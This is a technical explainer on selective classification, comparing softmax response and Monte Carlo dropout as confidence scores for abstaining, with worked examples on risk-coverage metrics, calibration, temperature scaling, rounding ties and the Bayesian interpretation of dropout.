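# Softmax Response and Monte Carlo Dropout as Confidence Scores for Abstention

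## Rejecting inputs by thresholding a confidence score

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets a classifier decline to label an input. An ordinary classifier assigns every input one label from a fixed list, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a slide of cells. When a selective classifier returns no label, the input usually goes to a person or to a further test. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a medical expert who cannot reach a conclusion from an unclear X-ray. The idea predates deep learning by decades. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, derived the best policy for a machine that reads badly printed characters and may reject some of them. A

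 recent example is *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), in which the system keeps its most confident readings of cervical smears and defers the rest.

A classifier that can abstain usually computes a confidence score for each input and answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Neural networks have two standard baseline scores. Softmax response is the largest output probability from one ordinary pass through the network. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs the same input through the network many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and computes statistics of the outputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tried both as abstention scores for image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. MC dropout requires many times more computation than softmax response, and the extra passes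 are meant to improve the decision about when to abstain.

The last layer of a classification network produces the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one raw number per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the network's answer is the class with the largest $p_j$. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each training step so that the network cannot come to depend on any single one. After training, all the units normally stay on.

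### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv write a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $g$ decides whether to answer. With a confidence score $\kappa$ and a threshold $\theta$, the decision is

$$g_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. On $n$ labelled test inputs, with $\ell_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and $0$ for a right one,

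$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\theta(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \ell_i \, g_\theta(x_i)}{\sum_{i} g_\theta(x_i)}.$$

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold decreases produces the risk-coverage curve.

The table lists ten inputs in order of their scores, and the predictions for three of them are wrong. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is set to that row's score.

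| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| .97 | right | 20% | 0 |
| .95 | right | 30% | 0 |
| .90 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 |
| .88 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
| .80 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| .70 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| .65 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| .60 | wrong | 90% | 1/3 |
| .55 | right | 100% | 3/10 |

Answering every input gives a risk of 30%. Abstaining on the four lowest scores reduces the risk to 1 in 6, and answering only the top three reduces it to zero. The risk does not fall steadily as coverage decreases. At 40% coverage it is 25%, higher than at 60%, because the wrong prediction at .90 is then one of only four answered. The zero risk at 30% coverage is based on just three inputs, so it is weak evidence about the risk on future inputs. Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee requires additional methods.

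### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold go? The classical answer assumes that the true probability of each class, given the input, is known, and that errors and refusals have fixed costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal $c$. Answering with the most probable class, whose probability is $p_{\max}$, then costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average, while refusing costs $c$. So the cheapest policy is to

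$$\text{reject when } p_{\max} < 1 - c.$$

This is Chow's rule. At $p_{\max} = 1 - c$, answering and refusing have the same expected loss. With a refusal loss of $c = 0.2$, the system answers only above .8, and as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of .88 and .96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, refusing is pointless if $c$ is one half or more, since the larger probability is never below one half.

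With $c = 0.2$, the rule accepts the six highest-scoring of the ten inputs if it answers at the tie. It makes one error and refuses four inputs, for a total loss of $1 + 4(0.2) = 1.8$, compared with 3 for answering all ten.

Neither assumption is easy to meet. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can meaningfully quantify the loss from disengaging an autopilot. The true class probabilities are also unknown, and a trained network only estimates them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe the common practice as a plug-in rule, which substitutes the network's output for the true probability in Chow's rule. The plug-in rule is optimal if the estimates are exact, but Chow's proof does not guarantee this otherwise. The estimates may well be inaccurate for inputs unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls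 abstention on such inputs novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, where the label itself is uncertain. Chow's derivation does not address novelty because it treats the probabilities as known.

### Why only the ordering matters

The cost assumption is the easier one to drop. Franc and colleagues consider two other goals: to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk under a target, and to make selective risk as low as possible while keeping coverage above a target. Chow had already used a version of the latter in 1957, minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both goals lead back to the same kind of policy as the fixed-cost version. The system ranks inputs by their probability of error and accepts from the safe end, stopping at a cut-off that depends on the target. (Inputs exactly at the cut-off may need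 a coin toss.)

This policy uses the probability of error only by comparing it with the cut-off, so any other score that puts the inputs in the same order works as well, provided the operator adjusts the cut-off to match. If every score in the table is squared, a threshold of .64 accepts the same six inputs as a threshold of .80 did on the original scores. Squaring the thresholds in the other rows also leaves the accepted inputs unchanged. The score doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, use the negative of a variance as the confidence score for MC dropout.

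Two scores with very different values are therefore equivalent for abstention if they rank the inputs in the same order. MC dropout improves on softmax response for this purpose only if it ranks the inputs better.

### Ordering and calibration

Calibration is a separate property. A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the score $t$, the prediction is right a fraction $t$ of the time:

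$$\Pr(\text{prediction right} \mid \text{score} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The ten scores above average .799 while the accuracy is .70, so this classifier is overconfident by about ten percentage points. Subtracting .099 from each score would make their average equal the accuracy, and lowering any threshold by the same amount would accept the same inputs as before.

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) illustrates the difference between calibration and the ability to separate correct from incorrect predictions with two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of .95 to every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is .6 whenever it is right and .4 whenever it is wrong. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its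 scores are useless for abstention because no threshold can separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Model B is badly calibrated, since its predictions at .6 are always right and those at .4 are always wrong, but a threshold of .5 removes all its errors.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a system that only selects inputs needs no calibration at any stage. An operator who wants to defer 20% of cases can set the cut-off using a validation set, even if the scores are uncalibrated. Calibration matters when the score is treated as a real probability, as in Chow's rule with a fixed rejection cost $c$, which compares the score with a threshold of $1 - c$.

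Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that recalibrating confidence scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set at each coverage unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides all logits by a constant $T$. This never changes the order of the classes within one input, but it can change the order of two inputs. For example, logits of (1, 0, −9) give a largest probability of .73 and logits of (1.5, 0, 0) give .69. With $T = 0.5$, these values become .88 and .91, so the second input now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot found that such reordering makes little difference. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but barely changed selective performance.

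### Error-detection AUROC and AURC

Researchers who compare scores usually want one number for the whole curve. Two are in common use, and they can disagree.

Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores give 0.5. The ten inputs have 7 correct and 3 wrong predictions, which form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The error at .90 has three correct predictions above it, the error at .70 has five and the error at .60 has six, so 14 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 14/21, or about 0.67.

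AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues compute it as the mean of the selective risks $R_k$ over the $n$ possible coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

The right-hand column of the table averages about 0.179. Conventions differ, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Jaeger and colleagues take the area under straight lines joining the points, which gives 0.164 for the same ten inputs. The Pap smear study also divides this area by the width of the coverage range, which would give 0.182. Tied scores need a convention too, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.

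AUROC measures only the ordering. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that AURC depends on both the quality of the ordering and the base error rate. If the scores are random, the expected selective risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so AURC equals the error rate too. It is 0.30 for a classifier that is 70% accurate and 0.05 for one that is 95% accurate, while AUROC is 0.5 for both. In the stock example, model A has useless scores but a much better AURC than model B, 0.05 compared with about 0.23.

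Excess-AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, but this does not remove the effect of accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot's formula for the best possible curve gives a perfect ordering an AURC of about 0.050 at 70% accuracy and 0.001 at 95%. Random scores then have an excess-AURC of 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%, a fivefold difference even though they are equally uninformative in both cases.

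AUROC can rise when the classifier gets worse, so it is not necessarily the better measure. Suppose the prediction at .55 were also wrong. This new error would be at the bottom of the ranking, where it is easy to catch, so AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 20/24, or 0.83, while AURC would worsen from 0.179 to 0.189. This is why Jaeger and colleagues argue for AURC as the main measure. Averaging over dropout passes can change the classifier's predictions, and therefore the set of errors used to compute AUROC, which complicates published comparisons of softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout.

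AURC also gives more weight to errors with higher confidence ranks. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites it as a weighted average of the errors, where each error's weight depends only on its rank. An error in position $k$ from the top raises the selective risk at every coverage from $k/n$ upwards, so its weight is $1/k + 1/(k+1) + \dots + 1/n$. In the example, the errors at .90, .70 and .60 have weights of 1.096, 0.479 and 0.211, which sum to 1.786 and, divided by ten, give the same 0.179 as before. The error at .90 accounts for more than 60% of the total. An error in first place would have a weight of 2.93. If the three errors were in positions one, nine and ten, AUROC would still be 14/21, but AURC would be 0.324, worse than the 0.30 expected from random scores.

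Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this weighting as a defect, and three of them had been among AURC's advocates in the paper by Jaeger and colleagues. They found a real case on CIFAR-10, a standard test of small photographs in ten classes. A score based on MC dropout had a better AURC than a rival method's score, although the rival was ahead in both accuracy and ordering. A few high-confidence errors, out of the rival's 446 in all, were enough to tip the comparison, and the photographs in question were ambiguous or carried the wrong label. Their alternative, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, where AURC counts them as a share of the answered ones. With accuracy $a$ it equals

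$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

which is 0.115 for the ten inputs, of which 0.07 comes from imperfect ordering and 0.045 from the error rate. On five of their six datasets, switching to this measure changed which of 13 scores made the top three.

That is a good reason not to read much into small AURC differences between scores. The curves are more reliable evidence, especially near the coverage at which a system will run. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers and found that the one with better accuracy and AURC could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while the other exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

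Even the full risk-coverage curve weights all errors equally. For a Pap smear classifier, a missed cancer and a false alarm each add one to the error count. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in usefulness, because one makes more serious mistakes.

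## Softmax response: the largest output probability as confidence

Softmax response is the largest of the softmax outputs, $\kappa(x) = \max_j p_j$. The network already computes these outputs in order to classify, so the score costs nothing extra. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, dividing the softmax fraction through by its largest term gives

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_j)}}.$$

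The score therefore depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (104, 101, 100) both have gaps of 3 and 4, so both give a score of .936. The score is $1/K$ when all the logits are equal and approaches 1 as every gap grows. With two classes, the only gap is the logit margin $m$, and the score is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$.

### From character readers to a standard baseline

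Thresholding a network's top output is an old practice. According to *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), LeCun and colleagues proposed a rejection strategy in 1989 that used the highest output, the second highest and the difference between them. *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons* (Cordella, De Stefano and colleagues, 1995) describes two reject rules that work with trained networks of any size, whatever the training algorithm. The user supplies a function that rates each combination of recognition, error and rejection rates, and the method sets the threshold that maximizes it. Cordella and colleagues tested the method on about 300,000 printed and handprinted characters.

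Those early networks did not necessarily end in a softmax. *Reliability Parameters to Improve Combination Strategies in Multi-Expert Systems*, a later paper by members of the same group (Cordella, Foggia and colleagues, 1999), describes a network whose outputs each lie between 0 and 1 but need not sum to 1. A character unlike anything in the training set can leave all the outputs near 0, while one that resembles two classes produces two similar high values. The paper's reliability measure, the highest output minus the second highest, is low in both cases. Softmax outputs must sum to 1, so with ten classes the largest is always at least 0.1, and an unfamiliar input cannot leave them all near 0.

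Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the largest softmax probability a standard point of comparison. They measured how well it separates correct from incorrect predictions and found an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It also worked on text, with an AUROC of 82% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper text.

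The name "softmax response" comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv, who described the score as long-standing folklore among neural network researchers. They knew of no rigorous explanation for it, but they reported an observation from a digit classifier. Among images that the network labelled "8", the active units in the second-to-last layer responded much more strongly on average when the label was right than when it was wrong. The difference was spread over many of the 128 units, and they expected it to carry through to the softmax. This is suggestive, but it mostly restates the fact that correct predictions get higher scores.

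### An argument from the training loss

Later work makes it possible to set out a fuller argument:

1. Training with the cross-entropy loss pushes the outputs towards the true class probabilities.
2. The largest output therefore rises with the true chance that the prediction is right.
3. Ranking inputs by their true chance of being right gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage.

Franc and colleagues proved the last step for any network, but the other two steps depend on how real networks behave.

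Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the true class probabilities for an input are $q_1, \dots, q_K$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_j q_j \log p_j,$$

and it is smallest when $p_j = q_j$ for every class. Suppose that images of a certain kind are cats 70% of the time and dogs otherwise. An output of .7 for "cat" has an expected loss of 0.611, an output of .9 has 0.765 and an output of .5 has 0.693. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

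That guarantee concerns the expected loss over all possible data, whereas training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples, each usually with a single label. A large enough network can bring the training loss close to zero by assigning a probability near 1 to every training label, including the dogs among the ambiguous images. Its outputs then no longer reflect the 70:30 split. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, discuss the apparent paradox that temperature scaling can correct a network even though it usually fits $T$ by minimising the same cross-entropy used to train it. The classical explanation is that the network overfitted, whereas a single parameter fitted to fresh data is unlikely to. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because modern networks can overfit without predicting any worse, and in theoretical studies of logistic regression, calibration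 does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

The outputs of a trained network are often not the true class probabilities, but for abstention the largest output only has to rank the inputs correctly.

Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, prove a version of the argument for systems that answer questions about video and sound. If the softmax response for each input equals the true chance of being right on that input, ranking by it gives the lowest possible risk at every coverage and hence the lowest AURC. They call this condition strong calibration, and it is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose 200 inputs all score .80, but the true chance of being right is .95 for half of them and .65 for the other half. The score is calibrated, since 80% of the predictions are right on average. But no threshold can separate the two halves, whereas a system with a better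 score could answer only the first hundred, with an error rate of 5%.

Tran and colleagues write that softmax response is optimal only under strong calibration. Their theorem shows that strong calibration is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, since a score with wrong values can still order the inputs correctly.

Softmax response meets even this weaker condition only approximately, at best. The AUROC values reported by Hendrycks and Gimpel show that its ordering is very informative, but they cannot show how much a better score would add. Comparisons with other scores are more useful for this, and their results are mixed.

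Feng and colleagues examined three methods that train a network with an extra output for deciding when to abstain. They kept the trained networks but ranked inputs by softmax response instead of the extra output, and report that this lowered selective risk across all their datasets and coverages. The specialised training had helped mainly by producing slightly better classifiers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, networks trained with the three methods were 86.2% to 86.5% accurate when they answered every input, against 85.7% for an ordinary network.

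Other scores improve on softmax response. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot came closer to the ideal ordering by averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks. Tran and colleagues added a small learned correction to softmax response and obtained better risk-coverage curves on all three of their systems. One of these systems was right on more than 77% of questions, but could answer only about 14% of them when softmax response had to keep its error rate to 1%. The claim that the top output rises with the chance of being right is therefore a useful approximation whose accuracy varies by task.

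### Does overconfidence matter?

Softmax response can separate correct predictions from wrong ones even when it is overconfident, which is a common objection to it. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, wrong predictions had an average softmax response of .86 on MNIST and .80 on CIFAR-10, so anyone who read these numbers as probabilities would trust most of the errors. The AUROC was still 97% and 93%, respectively, because correct predictions usually scored even higher.

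In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) isolate this point with a simulation of 10,000 inputs. Each input has its own chance $x$ of a correct prediction, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two models make identical predictions but have different confidence scores. Model 1's confidence is $x$, which equals its chance of being correct. Model 2's confidence is $0.9 + 0.1x$, which is never below 90%, although half its predictions are wrong.

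Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. It was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. The error-detection AUROC was 0.82 for both, since $0.9 + 0.1x$ puts the inputs in the same order as $x$. No other score could be expected to do better, because Model 1's confidence already equals the true chance of being right. The AUROC is below 1 because a prediction with a 90% chance of being right is sometimes wrong and one with a 10% chance is sometimes right.

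Model 2 also shows a gap in the reasoning of Tran and colleagues, who infer that a score with a lower mean squared error ranks inputs closer to the ideal order. A third model that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have a mean squared distance of 0.083 from the true chance of being right, compared with 0.27 for Model 2, but it would be useless for abstention because it gives every input the same score.

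The simulation answers the usual form of the objection, but it assumes that overconfidence preserves the ranking of the scores. Model 2 inflates its scores by a fixed formula, while a real network may inflate some scores more than others. For example, a network might assign .95 to blurred images, on which it is right 70% of the time, and .90 to sharp images, on which it is right 85% of the time. Both scores are too high, and the blurred images are wrongly ranked above the sharp ones. An average calibration error cannot distinguish this case from harmless overconfidence, which leaves the ranking intact. Testing whether overconfidence is damaging a selective classifier requires examining the ranking itself, for example with a risk-coverage curve.

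### Temperature scaling can change the ranking

Bernhardt and colleagues conclude from their simulation that temperature scaling has no effect on error detection. Tran and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because, they argue, it preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence. Both claims hold only for two classes, since temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are three or more.

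With two classes, the score at temperature $T$ is $1/(1 + e^{-m/T})$, which increases with the margin $m$ at every temperature. The input with the larger margin always ranks higher. With more classes, the score depends on several gaps at once, and the temperature changes how much each of them counts. Mattei and Loureiro give a convenient formula for the effect, in which each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

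$$p_j^{(T)} = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

The formula shows why changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two inputs, as in the earlier example. At $T = 0.5$ it squares each probability before rescaling, so the top values for inputs with probabilities (.50, .49, .01) and (.48, .26, .26) become about .51 and .63. The second input now ranks higher because none of its other classes has a probability close to that of its top class.

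The mistaken claim probably comes from a true statement about the predicted class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised temperature scaling for neural networks, points out that this method never changes the predicted class and so leaves accuracy unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property, but neither result concerns the order of the inputs.

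*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of three temperatures.

| Image | Class probabilities at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 0.3$ | Score at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .45, .40, .10, .05 | .594 | .450 | .328 |
| B | .20, .20, .40, .20 | .771 | .400 | .296 |
| C | .30, .38, .26, .06 | .575 | .380 | .299 |

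As $T$ approaches zero, the term for the second-largest logit dominates the sum in the denominator, and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. The margins are 0.12 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.24 for C, so B moves to the top at $T = 0.3$, and C overtakes A at lower temperatures. As $T$ becomes very large, all the classes count equally, and the ranking approaches that of the largest logit minus the average logit. This difference is 0.95 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.62 for C, which gives the order A, C, B, the same as at $T = 3$.

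Softmax response is the member of a family of scores with $T = 1$, and the argument from cross-entropy does not guarantee that this temperature gives the best ranking. Rabanser and Papernot saw little benefit from temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that earlier studies found real improvements in AUROC, but they consider the possible gain inherently limited.

### Ties caused by rounding

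Rounding in computer arithmetic can also change the ranking, sometimes substantially. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so any probability close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the logit margin exceeds about 17, so inputs with margins of 18 and 30 have the same softmax response. The limit is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

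Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when softmax response performed worse after they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. They then found that the problem could also occur at the usual 32-bit precision. The effect was greatest for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Theirs was pretrained on ImageNet, and it was both more accurate and more confident than their convolutional networks on most datasets. The table gives their results for the transformer, with AUROC in percent.

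| Dataset | Accuracy | Scores rounded to 1 (32-bit) | AUROC (32-bit) | AUROC (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 81.8% | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 97.9% | 52.6% | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.3% | 47.2% | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 30.3% | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.1% | 14.9% | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 98.0% | 14.5% | 96.4 | 96.4 |

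Both AUROC columns use the same network and predictions. On CIFAR-10, more precise arithmetic alone raises AUROC by nine percentage points, from 69.3% in 16-bit arithmetic, and reduces AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095.

Ties do harm only when they include wrong predictions, which is why the tissue slides show no loss even though one score in seven was rounded. On CIFAR-10, if a tie between a right and a wrong prediction counts as half, a loss of nine points means that at least 18% of all pairs of a right and a wrong prediction were tied, so at least a fifth of the network's errors had a score of exactly 1. The ties also remove the part of the risk-coverage curve below 82% coverage, because a threshold of 1 accepts 82% of the images and an operator who wants to answer fewer can't set a higher one.

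Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. A temperature of 2 halves every margin, so margins of 18 and 30 become 9 and 15, which give different scores in 32-bit arithmetic. With three or more classes, temperature scaling may also reorder other inputs, so the 64-bit conversion is cleaner. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the temperature is fitted to a calibration set with no errors, the best fit is zero, which would push essentially every score to 1. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above. Very accurate networks are most at risk, since even a network that is 98.8% accurate would make no errors on a random set of 50 images about half the time. Ranking inputs by the sum $\sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_j)}$, smallest first, also avoids the rounding problem. It gives the same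 order as softmax response, and floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1.

Rounding may therefore explain why some softmax baselines in the literature are weak. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem could affect any study that ranks inputs by the softmax response of a vision transformer. If a new score beats a 32-bit softmax baseline by five points of AUROC on such a network, the whole advantage could come from rounding, and the comparison needs repeating in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding mattered much less for convolutional networks in the same experiments. Their 32-bit and 64-bit AUROC never differed by more than 0.06 points, even on SVHN, where 17% of the scores were rounded. It therefore probably had little effect on Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 results, which also came from convolutional networks.

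Rounding could also bias a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout. When several inputs have a softmax response that rounds to 1, averaging over dropout passes breaks the tie if some passes give a noticeably lower probability. The averaged score can therefore recover part of an ordering that the logits of the single pass already contained. On a very confident network in 32-bit arithmetic, dropout could then appear to add information about errors when it had only avoided a rounding problem.

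## Monte Carlo dropout: repeated passes and the scores computed from them

Each pass of Monte Carlo dropout produces slightly different class probabilities for the same input, and several quantities computed from these probabilities can serve as the confidence score.

Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a layer with dropout during training as

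$$y = f(Wx) \circ m, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r, \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ its weights and $f$ its activation function. The symbol $\circ$ means that each unit's output is multiplied by its own entry in the mask $m$, and $r$ is the dropout rate. After training, an ordinary pass keeps every unit on and multiplies the outputs by $1 - r$, so that the next layer receives about the same total signal as before. Many programs divide by $1 - r$ during training instead, which has the same effect.

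MC dropout changes only what happens after training:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run the input through it with dropout still on, and record the vector of class probabilities.
3. Repeat with new random masks until there are $T$ vectors, $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(T)}$.
4. Reduce the $T$ vectors to a single number, the confidence score.

The weights are the same on every pass, so all the variation comes from the masks.

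### The Bayesian interpretation

Researchers had averaged dropout passes before, as a form of model averaging. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, named the procedure MC dropout and gave it a theoretical justification. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to every possible setting $\omega$, given the training data $D$. This distribution is the posterior, and a prediction averages over it:

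$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega.$$

If the data leave many settings of the model's weights plausible, those settings may give different predictions for a new input, and the differences measure what the model has not learned.

The integral is intractable for a deep network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout itself generates, in which each layer has a fixed weight matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero. With training inputs $X$, labels $Y$ and a prior $p(\omega)$, the quantity to minimise is

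$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big).$$

Drawing one random mask per training example estimates the first term, and for a classifier this estimate is the usual cross-entropy loss under dropout. The second term is approximately ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Standard dropout training with weight decay therefore fits $q$, and averaging the passes estimates the Bayesian prediction. The approximated model is a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer.

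Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained it with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, then ran 100 passes on each of 12 increasingly rotated images of a 1. As the rotation increased, the predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On the images in the middle, the probability of the predicted digit could range from near 0 to near 1 between passes, and they argued that a system should ask a person to label such an image. The illustration covers only one digit and doesn't measure how well the spread identifies errors. It also used dropout at only one layer, contrary to the assumption in the derivation.

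### Objections to the Bayesian interpretation

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. If someone starts with no view about a coin's chance of landing heads, their posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and about 0.045 after 70 heads in 100. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution need not narrow like this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the weights, and copying the data does not change the average.

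They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived". The lemma also holds the penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula divides it by the number of training examples, so copying the data would weaken the penalty and alter the trained weights. But a weaker penalty permits larger weights, which produce more variation between passes at a given dropout rate. The underlying problem is that the user fixes the rate in advance, so it cannot change with the data.

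Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the dropout rate must fall as the data grow. Their method learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. It replaces the on-or-off mask with a continuous approximation and adds a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5, less strongly as the dataset grows. In a test on noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictions were less spread out. Osband and colleagues reply that the method improves the approximation in the long run but has no guarantee about how fast it converges or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

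This reply applies only to networks that learn their dropout rate. The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* still describes the rate in MC dropout as a fixed value the user chooses.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that $q$ consists of isolated points, one for each possible dropout mask. If dropout can switch off each of $P$ weights, there are $2^P$ points. In a regression test with ten weights and a known true function, none of the 1,024 points matched the true function, which therefore had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with values between 0.8 and 4.3 for approximations based on normal distributions. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* attributes a flaw in the theory, an ill-defined variational objective,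 to the same mismatch between isolated points and a continuous posterior.

Giving the exact truth a probability of zero is not a serious fault for a confidence score. An ensemble of five separately trained networks also consists of isolated points, yet averaging five networks improved the ordering in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. Le Folgoc and colleagues' stronger objection is that dropout's points all come from setting entries of a single weight vector to zero, so their arrangement reflects the method rather than uncertainty about the weights. They suggest instead that dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a prior that favours sparse weights. On this reading, the masks are drawn directly from that prior without being updated by the data.

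Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the spread directly by fitting small networks to a one-dimensional curve, using training data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread from MC dropout stayed nearly constant, and a two-dimensional test gave the same result. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points restored much of the expected pattern of uncertainty, but required training several networks.

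Gal and Ghahramani had seen different behaviour when they extrapolated atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements. Far from the data, the spread increased in their networks with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit, but stayed bounded in those with tanh units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. The result therefore depends on the network and the task, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to reject the method altogether.

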